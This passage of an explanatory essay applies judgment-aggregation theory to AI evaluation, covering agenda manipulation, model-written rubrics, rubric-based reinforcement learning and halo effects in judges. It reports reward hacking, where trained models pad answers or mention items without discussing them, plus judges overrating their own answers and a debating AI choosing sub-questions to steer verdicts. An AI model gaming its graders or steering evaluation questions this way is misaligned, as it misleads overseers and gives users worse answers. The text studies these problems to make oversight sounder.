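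The splits discussed so far all contain the same information. Someone with more freedom in writing the sub-questions can replace a question with others that only sometimes settle it. Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, imagines the chair of a central bank who wants the board to conclude that prices will rise, although two of its three members think they won't. The chair removes that question and has the board vote instead on whether the economy will grow and whether growth would raise prices. One member says yes to both. The second expects no growth but thinks growth would raise prices, and the third expects growth but thinks it wouldn't raise prices. Both propositions pass by two to one, and together they imply that prices will rise.

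Dietrich distinguishes three kinds of protection against such moves:

- *Basic*: changing the other questions never reverses the group's answer to a question that stays on the agenda.
- *Full*: it never reverses a conclusion that follows from the group's answers either.
- *Focal*: it never reverses an answer or conclusion that every evaluator shares.

When the agenda has more than one question, only a dictatorship or a procedure that ignores the evaluators provides full protection. If the group must adopt any answers that its members give unanimously, then on almost all agendas only a dictatorship provides both basic and focal protection. The main exception is a set of questions in which each "yes" implies the next, such as whether an answer contains at most one error, at most two, and so on. For these questions, majority voting provides both kinds of protection.

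Focal protection alone is achievable, but the premise-based procedure does not provide it. In the earlier case with three criteria, the group accepts advice that every evaluator rejects, and asking one direct question instead of the three would reverse the verdict.

*Bundling Attacks in Judgment Aggregation* (Alon, Falik and colleagues, 2013) shows that whoever writes the questions can also change the result just by merging them. Suppose five evaluators judge whether an answer cites its sources, defines its terms and mentions exceptions. Two evaluators say no to all three questions, and the other three each say yes to a different pair. Every question fails by three votes to two. If the evaluators are instead asked only whether the answer is thorough, and say yes when they think it meets at least two of the three requirements, it passes by three votes to two.

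This power is limited by how often evaluators agree with the author. Alon and colleagues studied evaluators who independently agree with the author on each question with the same probability. If that probability is at least one half and there are many questions, some grouping almost always gives the author every result they want. If it is below one half, grouping almost never wins them even one, unless there are very few evaluators compared with questions. At exactly one half, separate votes would give the author about half of the results, but an efficient method usually finds a grouping that gives the author all of them. Real opinions are correlated, so the boundary at one half will be less sharp in practice.

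### Evaluators who answer strategically

Evaluators can also influence the derived verdict by misreporting. As we saw, evaluator 2 can get the advice rejected by falsely calling it inaccurate. Dietrich and List ask when people would want to do this in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007). They distinguish *outcome-oriented* people, who care only whether the group's overall verdict matches their own, from *reason-oriented* people, who care only whether the group's answers to the sub-questions match their own.

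Under the conclusion-based procedure, neither reason-oriented nor outcome-oriented people gain anything by lying. Under the premise-based procedure, reason-oriented people still have no reason to lie. If evaluator 2 thinks the advice is accurate and wants the group to judge accuracy and respect correctly, calling it inaccurate can only make the group less likely to reach the answer she thinks is right. But outcome-oriented people who reject the advice do at least as well by answering "no" to every sub-question as by answering truthfully, whatever the others do.

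If evaluators 2 and 3 both do that, each criterion fails by two to one and the group rejects the advice, as it would in a direct vote. Dietrich and List prove that this holds for "and" and "or" rules generally: when people are outcome-oriented and follow such strategies, the two procedures give the same overall verdict. But the developer's records then list the advice as both inaccurate and disrespectful, although a majority believes neither, and someone using them to repair the system would look for two faults.

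People can be relied on to vote honestly under the conclusion-based procedure only if they want the group's verdict to match their own judgment. Dietrich and List give the example of an oil company owner who believes that carbon dioxide emissions warm the planet but does not want the group to agree, because taxes would rise. The owner may lie even when voting directly on the conclusion. Hired evaluators usually have no comparable stake in the verdict, but users who rate answers on a political topic may well have one.

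Model judges can bias their verdicts on sub-questions towards a particular outcome without acting strategically. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models overrate their own answers even when they grade them against a rubric. This significantly distorted some models' scores on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with expert-written rubrics. The bias was comparatively low for criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify. Splitting a judgment into sub-questions therefore protects less against this bias when the sub-questions are matters of opinion.

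### When a model writes the questions

An AI system that proposes the sub-questions can change the verdict even if every evaluator answers honestly. In prover-estimator debate, for example, the prover splits the claim into sub-questions, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the correct verdict by the human answers to them. If our three evaluators decide those answers by majority vote, a prover that defends the advice can ask about a and b, and one that attacks it can ask about a and s. Each prover would then be arguing for a verdict that is correct by this definition, given the questions it chose.

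In rubric grading, models already write many of the questions. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), for example, instructs a model to read only the user's request, sketch what a strong answer would cover and how an answer might fail, and write four to seven questions that can be checked independently. Many different lists of questions could satisfy these instructions.

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model judge's accuracy depends on who writes the questions. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers, and experts wrote a rubric of two to ten yes-or-no questions for each request. Models that wrote their own rubrics picked the answer people preferred about 58% of the time. Human-written rubrics raised accuracy by 27 percentage points. Giving the models more computation when judging did not close the gap, which suggests that the weakness lay in the questions they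 wrote.

The gap is probably smaller on ordinary requests, because Zhang and colleagues looked for difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Their results also provide little evidence about contested values, since a senior reviewer removed subjective criteria from the human rubrics. The model-written rubrics differed in substance from the human ones, often leaving out unstated requirements, such as rest breaks in a walking tour for elderly people.

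According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), model-written rubrics tend to emphasise format and length, neglect feasibility and safety, and may do more harm than having no rubric. The survey also cites Siro and colleagues, who found that one model's rubrics are consistent with each other but differ considerably from another model's. A developer who chooses the model that writes the rubrics therefore also chooses the agenda.

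The rubric writer's influence does not depend on one particular judge. In *GenRubric* (2026), models trained to write better rubrics kept their advantage over untrained ones when a different model marked the criteria. Even rewording or reordering the same criteria can shift a model's scores, though *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) reduced the shifts by first converting each rubric into a fixed scoring specification.

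Some results are much more stable. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on investment banking tasks, tripled the weight of one category of criteria at a time, and no model moved by more than one place in the ranking. But that ranking averages over many tasks, so verdicts on single outputs could change without affecting it. The test also changed only the weights, not the questions. At least four experienced bankers had reviewed each task and agreed on its criteria.

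The theory also assumes that a judge answers the question it receives. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines whether a rubric's wording can suggest a verdict regardless of the answer being judged. It cites research showing that language models often rely on superficial cues in the wording instead of the intended meaning. A developer who uses model judges to compare ways of splitting a question could therefore mistake a reaction to the wording for a real difference between the sub-questions.

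### Fixing the questions, comparing splits and inviting an opponent

The simplest safeguard is to fix the sub-questions before anyone sees the outputs, as the experts did for RubricBench. An author who does not know how evaluators will judge an output cannot choose sub-questions to produce a particular verdict. But an AI system that has learned to predict people's opinions may still be able to. Fixing the sub-questions early also does not help with requirements that the author overlooks. Human examples help with those. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that model-written rubrics came closer to human ones when the model first saw rubrics for similar requests.

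A developer can also compare several splits, often without asking the evaluators anything more. Each evaluator's stored answers to a and b are enough to work out what that evaluator should say about s. If more than half of the evaluators give identical answers to every question, all equivalent splits lead to the same verdict. If the splits lead to different verdicts, the verdict depends on the choice of questions, and the developer can look at the case more closely.

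Nobody can compare every split, though. Two yes-or-no questions have 3 equivalent pairs, counting the original, but three questions have 840 equivalent sets and four have about 54 billion. Someone must select a few to compare, which is another choice of agenda. The calculated answers may also differ from the ones people would give if asked, as the experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues suggests.

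An opponent could search for the flaws instead. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes an answer that meets every criterion in a rubric but has a serious defect. If a judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric so that the answer fails. For example, one rubric checked only whether an answer named Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also placed Paris in Asia got full marks. After up to seven rounds, the rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one step. The gains were over 8 percentage points on knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, but under 5 on coding, chat and safety.

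This method finds missing criteria by searching only for bad answers that the rubric accepts, so it does not look for good answers that the rubric rejects. It also cannot distinguish asking about a and b from asking about a and s, because a single consistent judge's answers give the same derived verdict either way. The difference appears only when the developer pools several people's answers.

For a panel, the opponent would have to propose another split. Under an "and" rule, an opponent free to choose any split could overturn almost any acceptance that a direct vote would not support. It would list the combination in which the output meets every criterion, then add combinations that no evaluator gave until the list held half of all possible combinations. One of its sub-questions would be "Is the correct combination on this list?" Only evaluators who accept the whole output would say yes.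 If they are a minority, the group says no, and the derived verdict becomes rejection. In the advice example, the list is "both" and "neither", so the question is s.

This works whenever enough combinations are unused, as they always are with eleven evaluators and twenty criteria. But if a majority accepts the whole, no equivalent split can overturn the acceptance. Requiring an acceptance to survive every equivalent split would therefore amount to a direct vote. To keep the procedure premise-based, the developer has to limit the opponent to questions that evaluators would recognise as reasonable. For a question of value, someone still has to decide which questions are reasonable.

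## Experiments comparing item-by-item with overall scoring of AI answers

The choice of sub-questions matters even more when a developer trains a model on the answers to them, because the model learns to write whatever scores well. Since 2025, several research groups have trained language models on rubric scores, and some have varied the method for combining a judge's marks into one number. These experiments come closest to a practical comparison of verdicts derived from sub-questions with direct overall verdicts, although AI models did nearly all the judging.

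### From marks to a reward

In this kind of training, a model writes several answers to the same request, a judge scores each one, and the training makes answers like the better-scoring ones more likely. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn a rubric into a score in two ways. The first is additive scoring. The judge decides whether an answer meets each of k criteria, and the reward is

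r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ).

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it does not, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight, which is 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. The second way is *whole-list scoring*, in which the judge reads the answer with all the criteria and gives a single rating from 1 to 10.

Suppose the rubric for the woman with failing eyesight has two essential criteria, that the advice is accurate and that it respects her wishes. It also has an important criterion, that the advice suggests changes to the house, and an optional one, that it mentions a support group. Advice that meets only the two essential criteria gets 2.0 of 3.0 points. Advice that ignores her wishes but meets the other three criteria also gets 2.0. Additive scoring rates the two answers equally, while a judge who rates each answer as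 a whole can score the second much lower.

Additive scoring resembles the premise-based procedure, since a fixed formula turns verdicts on individual criteria into an overall verdict. Whole-list scoring resembles the conclusion-based procedure, except that the judge sees the criteria. But a single model usually does all the judging, so a discursive dilemma cannot arise, and the results are graded scores instead of votes to accept or reject. If one judge's additive score and overall opinion favour different answers, then probably the list lacks something the judge cares about, the formula combines the marks differently from the judge, or some of the marks are wrong.

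### Training with and without a rubric

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, separately on about 20,000 medical questions and about 20,000 scientific ones. For each question, another model used a reference answer to write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, judged the answers during training. Different versions of the small model learned from additive scores, whole-list scores, or 1-to-10 ratings by a judge that saw no rubric.

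Whole-list scoring did best overall. Compared with ratings without a rubric, it improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with expert-written rubrics, and by up to 7% on a multiple-choice science exam. Additive scoring also beat the untrained model, but using the same general criteria for every question did worse than using rubrics written for each question. Gunjal and colleagues say fixed weights are easier to interpret but hard to tune and sometimes brittle, and they leave the choice to developers.

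Part of the gain came from the reference answers. In a second experiment, the researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench requests and tested on 1,000 others. The score was 23.9% when the ratings used neither a rubric nor a reference answer, and 31.7% when they used a reference answer. Whole-list scoring reached 35.9% with model-written rubrics based on reference answers, 32.0% with model-written rubrics made without them, and 34.8% with human-written rubrics.

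HealthBench scores are also weighted sums over a rubric, and in the main experiment GPT-4o-mini assigned them too. A model that has learned to cover the points on such lists will do well on HealthBench, whether or not someone reading the whole answer would prefer it. The gain was much smaller on the science exam, which avoids this problem because each question has one correct option.

### A model that wins with the rubric and loses without it

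*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared item-by-item and overall verdicts on the same answers. Reward hacking means raising a score without getting better at what the score is supposed to measure. The researchers trained another version of Qwen2.5-7B with additive scoring, then had a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) compare its answers with those it gave before training.

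The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of 500 medical questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without it. Of the 432 questions without ties, the winner differed between the two methods on 312, and on 304 of those the panel chose the trained model when using the rubric. The panel voted on winners rather than on individual criteria, so majority voting on the criteria did not cause this conflict.

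The judges without the rubric also rated both models' answers from 1 to 7.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved, while answers nearly tripled in length and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues link this to the rubrics, where 90.2% of the weight was on criteria met by including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and 8.6% was on criteria met by avoiding something, such as errors or invented details. After training, the model met 42.5% of the first kind by weight, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the second kind, down from 51.6%.

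The verdicts without the rubric were not purely direct, because the judges had to rate each answer on the five general qualities in the table before giving an overall score. They were also instructed to score a long list with several mistakes lower than a shorter answer with none, which counts against the trained model's style. Even a simple average of the five qualities falls, from 5.36 to 4.57. A verdict derived from these five ratings therefore agrees with the overall scores and contradicts the rubric, which suggests that the problem lay in the rubric's questions.

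The two methods conflicted less on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics and 22.5% of the weight was on criteria that require something to be absent. The methods agreed on 58.5% of the questions without ties, compared with 27.8% in the first test, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24.

The results above come from a model trained with a fairly accurate judge, GPT-OSS-120B. When a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, was used in training, the overall rating of medical answers fell more than twice as far. On science questions, the rating fell by 0.31 with GPT-OSS-120B and by 1.65 with GPT-4o-mini. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model in each setting, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

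### The same criteria, combined differently

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) starts from the same reversal but attributes it to the weighted sum. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions whose rubrics mostly had 20 to 30 criteria each. Doubao-mini was the judge during training, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the results in two ways. *Coverage* is the HealthBench score under criteria written for each question. *Appropriateness* is the score under separate criteria that physicians agreed on and the researchers kept out of training, such as whether an answer clearly states that someone needs emergency care.

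With additive scoring, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that wordiness should not distract the user from seeking care.

The researchers then kept the criteria word for word and changed how they turned into a reward. In one version, they sorted the criteria into two to five groups, such as recognising an emergency or explaining the likely tests, and a group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it. If group g has total weight W_g, the reward is

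r = Σ W_g s_g / Σ W_g,

where s_g is 1 if the answer meets all the group's criteria and 0 otherwise. This is an "and" rule within each group and a weighted sum across groups.

Unlike additive scoring, grouping rewards a model more for learning to meet a criterion when it already tends to meet the others in the group. Suppose a group has four criteria worth one point each, and the model meets each with probability 0.5, independently. Learning to meet one of them every time adds 0.5 points on average under additive scoring but only 0.25 under grouping, because the group earns points only when the other three are also met. If the model already meets each criterion with probability 0.9, the same improvement adds 0.1 points under additive scoring and 0.29 under grouping.

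The results below are averages over three training runs, except for the untrained model.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Additive | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Additive, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Additive, new weights | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Additive, one criterion added | 33.7 | 34.2 | 10,600 |
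| Grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Whole-list | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| Grouped and rewritten | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |

Grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness and whole-list scoring recovered almost 40%, with no loss of coverage. Limiting the length of answers barely helped, so length alone does not explain the fall in appropriateness. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and giving no weight to formatting and duplicates did not help either. The researchers report only this one set of weights, and a much larger weight on critical criteria might have worked better.

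For the last row, the researchers rewrote each group as a short description with a *failure clause*, which names a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the whole group fail. This did slightly better than plain grouping. The pattern was similar for a larger model, Qwen3-8B, whose appropriateness was 62.5 before training, 29.5 after training with additive scoring and 47.6 after training with whole-list scoring.

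Every trained model in the table still scored far below the untrained one on appropriateness. The untrained model's answers were cautious and short, and left out much of what the question-specific criteria require. Part of the drop may therefore come from giving fuller answers, and a developer has to decide how much appropriateness to give up for better coverage.

No physician read the trained models' answers, but the researchers checked DeepSeek-V4-Pro against 60,896 labels from physicians on other answers. It scored 0.62 for agreement with a physician, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. It did worst on complex responses, where it scored 0.45 and the average physician scored 0.57.

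### Science, dialogue and writing

The same researchers trained separate models on science questions, general dialogue and writing tasks. To compare domains, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored all answers on four general criteria: whether an answer addresses the main request first, fits the user's situation, avoids useless or repeated material, and separates established claims from uncertain ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna also compared whole answers without a rubric. The last two columns count only the pairs on which a judge reached a clear verdict.

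| | Change in appropriateness after additive training | DeepSeek prefers the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna prefers the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 66% | 94% |
| Science | −11.2 | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0% | 1% |

On writing tasks, both the derived and the direct verdicts favoured the trained model. The researchers could not explain why, but suggested that a model may work extra material into a story instead of adding it at the end.

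In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's marks on the four criteria favoured the untrained model, but it chose the trained model's answers in 262 of 300 direct comparisons and the untrained model's in only 3. Almost none of the answers it chose passed the criterion about useless or repeated material. The trained model's answers were more complete, which the four criteria do not measure, and this apparently outweighed their extra length in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's comparisons but not in GPT-5.6-luna's. A developer who replaces a formula with an overall rating therefore adopts the judge's own connection rule without seeing it.

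The alternatives to additive scoring also helped less in science than in dialogue, where grouping and whole-list scoring each recovered most of the loss. In science, grouping the criteria without rewording them gained 2.6 points over additive scoring, and whole-list scoring gained between 0.5 and 3.2 in three runs, while rewriting the groups gained 7.5. On ResearchQA, a test that rewards thorough surveys of research, additive scoring did slightly better than the rewritten groups (62.9 against 61.1).

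### Missing criteria or faulty combination

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to what the rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to how the marks are added. The second study has evidence for both explanations. Adding one criterion, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user, raised appropriateness under additive scoring from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping did. Combining this criterion with whole-list scoring raised appropriateness to 44.1, so each change helped even when the other was in place.

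However, the extra criterion required almost the same thing as the physicians' criteria used in the test, and its weight was between a fifth and a half of the combined weight of all the others. The result shows that additive scoring can work better when the developer knows what is missing, but not that developers will usually find out in time.

A test that involved no training helps separate the two explanations. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured how the rewards changed, in points out of 100.

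| Edit | Additive | Grouped | Whole-list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 |
| Recommend an unnecessary, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

The first row supports the explanation based on faulty combination, because additive scoring gave credit for merely mentioning an item, while grouping the same criteria did not.

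The second row suggests that the rubric was missing criteria. No criterion forbade unnecessary tests, so additive scoring did not penalise them. Whole-list scoring did, presumably because a judge that gives one overall rating can object to things that are not on the list. Whole-list scoring may therefore have succeeded in training partly because it filled gaps in the rubric, so its success is weaker evidence against the weighted sum than the success of grouping is.

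The third row shows a problem for all three methods. Deleting the most important advice lowered the score by about the same small amount as rewording the answer raised it, even when the judge rated the whole answer.

Even grouping is not a perfect test of the formula, because it also changed the questions the judge answered. The judge read all the criteria in a group and gave one verdict on whether the answer met them all, instead of marking each criterion separately and leaving a program to apply the "and" rule. Judges make mistakes on questions like this. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases where a training judge wrongly gave credit, and about a third involved a criterion that required two things when the answer had only one. Researchers could isolate the formula's effect by storing the marks on single criteria and computing the grouped reward from them.

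Mistaken marks alone can also produce a reversal. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had two judges score a model's answers during training, using the same rubrics and the same weighted sum. The score from GPT-4o-mini, which supplied the training reward, kept rising to 72%. The score from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31.2% and then fell. A gap in the rubrics or the formula can't explain this difference, since both judges used the same ones. The model had apparently learned to write answers that the weaker judge marked too generously.

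They therefore leave out a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut is rewarded every time. Late in training, leaving out about half raised the stronger judge's average score from 28.2 to 30.1 on difficult medical questions and from 50.4 to 57.4 on research questions. The researchers also found that near-duplicate criteria reward the same behaviour twice, which gives some qualities more weight than the developer intended. Leaving out similar criteria together improved the results further.

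The studies do not support the idea that one cause explains every reversal. In medicine, both the list and the weighted sum contributed. The loss that remained after both were changed could come from further gaps, mistaken marks, or adding scores across groups, which still lets an answer make up for failing one group by doing well on another. Other methods limit this compensation with gates or with graphs showing which criteria depend on others.

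### Whether the part verdicts are separate

Additive scoring assumes that a judge marks each criterion independently of their opinion of the rest of the answer, but people find this difficult. In the *halo effect*, which Edward Thorndike described in 1920, a rater's general impression of something influences their ratings of its separate qualities.

In the extreme case, every part verdict is a copy of the direct verdict. An evaluator marks the advice both accurate and respectful if she likes it, and neither if she dislikes it. The derived and direct verdicts then always agree, but the part verdicts add no information, so the developer cannot use them to work out what to repair.

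Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, examine ratings of 1,600 news summaries by five crowd workers and three experts. Each person rated coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance from 1 to 5. To see whether raters distinguished between these criteria, the researchers measured how closely the median scores on one criterion matched those on another, where 1 means identical scores and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The average was 0.45 for the crowd workers and 0.05 for the experts, so the crowd workers distinguished between the criteria much less than the experts did.

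Both groups rated the same texts, so any tendency for good summaries to be good in several ways would affect both. The experts' average was low, but two pairs of criteria were clearly related, coherence with relevance (0.52) and consistency with fluency (0.43). The other four pairs were slightly negative. Part of the difference between the groups may also come from the measure, which counts two criteria as different if one usually gets higher scores, even when both rise and fall together. The experts gave 86% of the summaries full marks for fluency, whereas the crowd's most common score was 4 on every criterion.

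The crowd workers' failure to mark the criteria separately is more worrying because their ratings hardly matched the experts' on any criterion. Agreement was close to zero for coherence and relevance and below zero for consistency and fluency. A developer who hires crowd workers to fill in a rubric may get four scores that all reflect one unreliable overall judgment.

Two AI models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, rated the same summaries with a separate prompt for each criterion. Their average agreement between criteria was 0.10 and 0.06 respectively, close to the experts' figure, but they grouped the criteria differently from the experts. Gemma 3 gave similar scores for coherence and fluency, which the experts scored differently, and very different scores for consistency and fluency, which the experts scored similarly. So a judge can give distinct scores on the four criteria without understanding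 them as experts do.

The evidence from essay marking is less favourable to model judges. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measures residual halo, the correlation between a judge's scores on different traits that remains after a statistical model allows for real differences in quality. Residual halo averaged 0.26 across twelve model judges, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. This average was clearly higher than the figures for human raters with little halo and about the same as for those with a lot. But the human figures depended heavily on the analysis. They ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the researchers analysed the human raters alone, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when they analysed the same raters together with the models. The paper therefore warns against comparing halo figures across studies that use different tests or calibrations, and applies this warning to its own planned comparison.

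An obvious precaution is to ask about each criterion in a separate request, as Cao and colleagues did with their 87 attributes. The training experiments often did not do this. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, *Rubric Dropout* and the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training judge marked all the criteria of an additive rubric in a single reply.

This may matter less for current models than for people. Mahmoud and colleagues found that marking each criterion in isolation changed a judge's agreement with medical experts by less than 1.5 percentage points. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested three language models on nine sets of texts that people had already rated. The models gave a verdict on each criterion, whether they saw the criteria one at a time or all at once, and the study's main conclusions were the same either way. Neither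 result rules out a halo effect, because a model that reads the whole answer can form a general impression of it even when asked about only one criterion.

Adding more model judges may not help much, because large panels are accurate when their members' errors are independent, and these models often make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, an inexpensive classifier that chooses among fixed answers without writing text. On the graded criteria where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its mistake, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. The median verdict of several judges was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

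## Procedures that use both the parts and the whole

Whole-list scoring draws on both the parts and the whole, because the judge reads the criteria and then gives a single rating. But it doesn't record verdicts on the individual criteria, so nobody can see when they conflict with the overall rating. A developer who collects those verdicts separately from direct verdicts on the whole can check each against the other, but then needs a way to combine them and handle conflicts.

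### Judging the parts before the whole

One option is to change only the order of the questions, so that evaluators score every part before they discuss the whole. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, sets out such a method for company boards in MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*. They call it the *mediating assessments protocol*. A board that is considering a takeover would go through four steps:

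1. A team lists a handful of key attributes in advance, such as expected savings and hidden liabilities.
2. The team rates each attribute using only the evidence about that attribute, and ignores how important it is.
3. The board goes through the ratings one by one and accepts or amends each, while members hold back general comments about the deal.
4. With all the ratings on display, the board discusses the deal as a whole and votes.

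The delay protects against the halo effect, since an early impression of the deal would otherwise influence every rating. The evidence comes from interviews of recruits in the Israeli Army, where Kahneman found in 1956, while serving there, that interviewers' overall ratings predicted recruits' success poorly. He had interviewers score six traits separately instead, and a simple average of the scores predicted better. An intuitive rating given after scoring the traits was also useful, and combining it with the average predicted best.

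The protocol has no fixed weights, because executives reject formulas that leave no room for intuition or for interactions between criteria. Instead, the board first considers any make-or-break question, such as whether a new technology will work. The MIT Sloan Management Review article reports that one venture capital firm found the method quicker and credited it with some better decisions, but the article gives no measured results for boards.

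The protocol does not remove the discursive dilemma. In the original advice example, the group would display two favourable ratings and then reject the advice, though everyone would at least see the contradiction. Evaluators 2 and 3 might instead defer to the displayed ratings and accept the advice, which would hide the conflict again.

### Four ways of asking a model judge

The best way to ask for a judgment may depend on the task. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov et al., 2026) describes how the company T-Tech evaluates a language model that serves more than 200 internal applications. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, compared pairs of answers in four ways. The researchers measured its agreement with human experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

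| What the judge does | Summaries | Content generation |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an overall verdict without criteria | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Gives an overall verdict with the criteria as guidance | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Marks each criterion, and a formula gives the verdict | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Marks each criterion, then gives an overall verdict | 0.58 | 0.79 |

A judge that marked every criterion did worse on summaries than one that saw no criteria, but marking the criteria helped a lot with content generation. On both tasks, the judge's overall verdict after marking the criteria agreed with the experts better than the formula's verdict did.

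On summaries, the weak point seems to have been DeepSeek-V3's marks. The formula itself was probably not at fault. Under it, an answer that fails any objective criterion loses, and the subjective criteria decide only if neither answer fails one. Three human annotators also marked each criterion and gave separate overall verdicts. Tsymboi and colleagues applied the formula to each annotator's marks, took the majority of the three results, and compared it with the annotators' consensus overall verdict. Kappa was 0.85 for summaries and 0.87 for content generation.

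The human figures may overstate how well the formula works, because the same people supplied the marks and the verdicts and may have kept them consistent. The figures also provide no evidence about the discursive dilemma, because the researchers derived each person's verdict before pooling.

### When a formula predicts better than an expert

In research on hiring and university admissions, by contrast, formulas have predicted performance better than experts on average. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 17 studies in which experts and formulas used much the same information about applicants, such as test scores and interview ratings. The table gives the average correlation between each method's predictions and how the applicants later did.

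| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Results in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Average grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts knew the jobs and organisations, and many had more information about the applicants than the formula used. Under the strictest correction for weights fitted to a single sample, the formula lost its lead on two of the outcomes but never fell behind the experts. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, covered a wider range of studies on health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies.

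Kuncel and colleagues attribute the gap to experts weighing the same evidence differently from one applicant to the next, which usually makes their predictions worse. A weighted sum built from an expert's own past judgments even predicts better than the expert. Kuncel and colleagues also cite research which found that adding experts' judgments to a good formula barely improves its predictions.

That last finding is in tension with the army interviews, where the delayed rating did improve prediction. The interviewers had met the recruits, so they may have noticed things that the six scores left out. But the army result doesn't justify dropping the formula, since the best predictor there included the average score.

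How far this carries over to AI oversight depends on what the results are checked against. An expert's prediction about a job applicant can be checked against how well the applicant performs once hired. The T-Tech study used the annotators' own judgment as the standard, so a method scored well by matching what people think of the whole. A developer can check the accuracy of the advice to the woman with failing eyesight against an outcome, such as how her condition progresses. But someone's judgment may be the only standard for whether the advice respects her wishes.

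### Learning the connection rule from direct verdicts

If experts weight the parts roughly correctly but inconsistently, a developer can collect their part verdicts and direct verdicts, fit one connection rule to them, and apply it to everyone. Cao and colleagues did a version of this for model judges by reweighting 87 attributes, and an earlier proposal concerned peer review.

The organisers of a 2013 conference on artificial intelligence had tried to write the rule by hand. Reviewers scored papers from 1 to 6 on eight criteria, and the instructions told them to strongly accept any paper that scored 5 or 6 on at least one criterion and did not score 1 on any. The organisers wanted to favour exciting but imperfect papers. However, a clearly written paper that was below average in every other way also qualified. Many reviewers ignored the instructions.

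Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018), in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, learn the rule from the reviews instead. Let xᵢₐ be reviewer i's scores for paper a on the criteria, and yᵢₐ the same reviewer's overall recommendation. The learned rule f may take any form, provided that higher scores never lower the recommendation. Among all such rules, the method picks one that minimises

L(p, q) = [ Σᵢ ( Σₐ |yᵢₐ − f(xᵢₐ)|ᵖ )^(q/p) ]^(1/q).

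The exponents p and q determine how heavily large errors count, within one reviewer's papers and across reviewers respectively. No correct answer exists against which to tune them, so Noothigattu and colleagues looked for values that satisfy three conditions when reviewers agree on the criteria scores and differ only in their recommendations:

- *Consensus*: if all reviewers give a paper the same recommendation, the rule gives it too.
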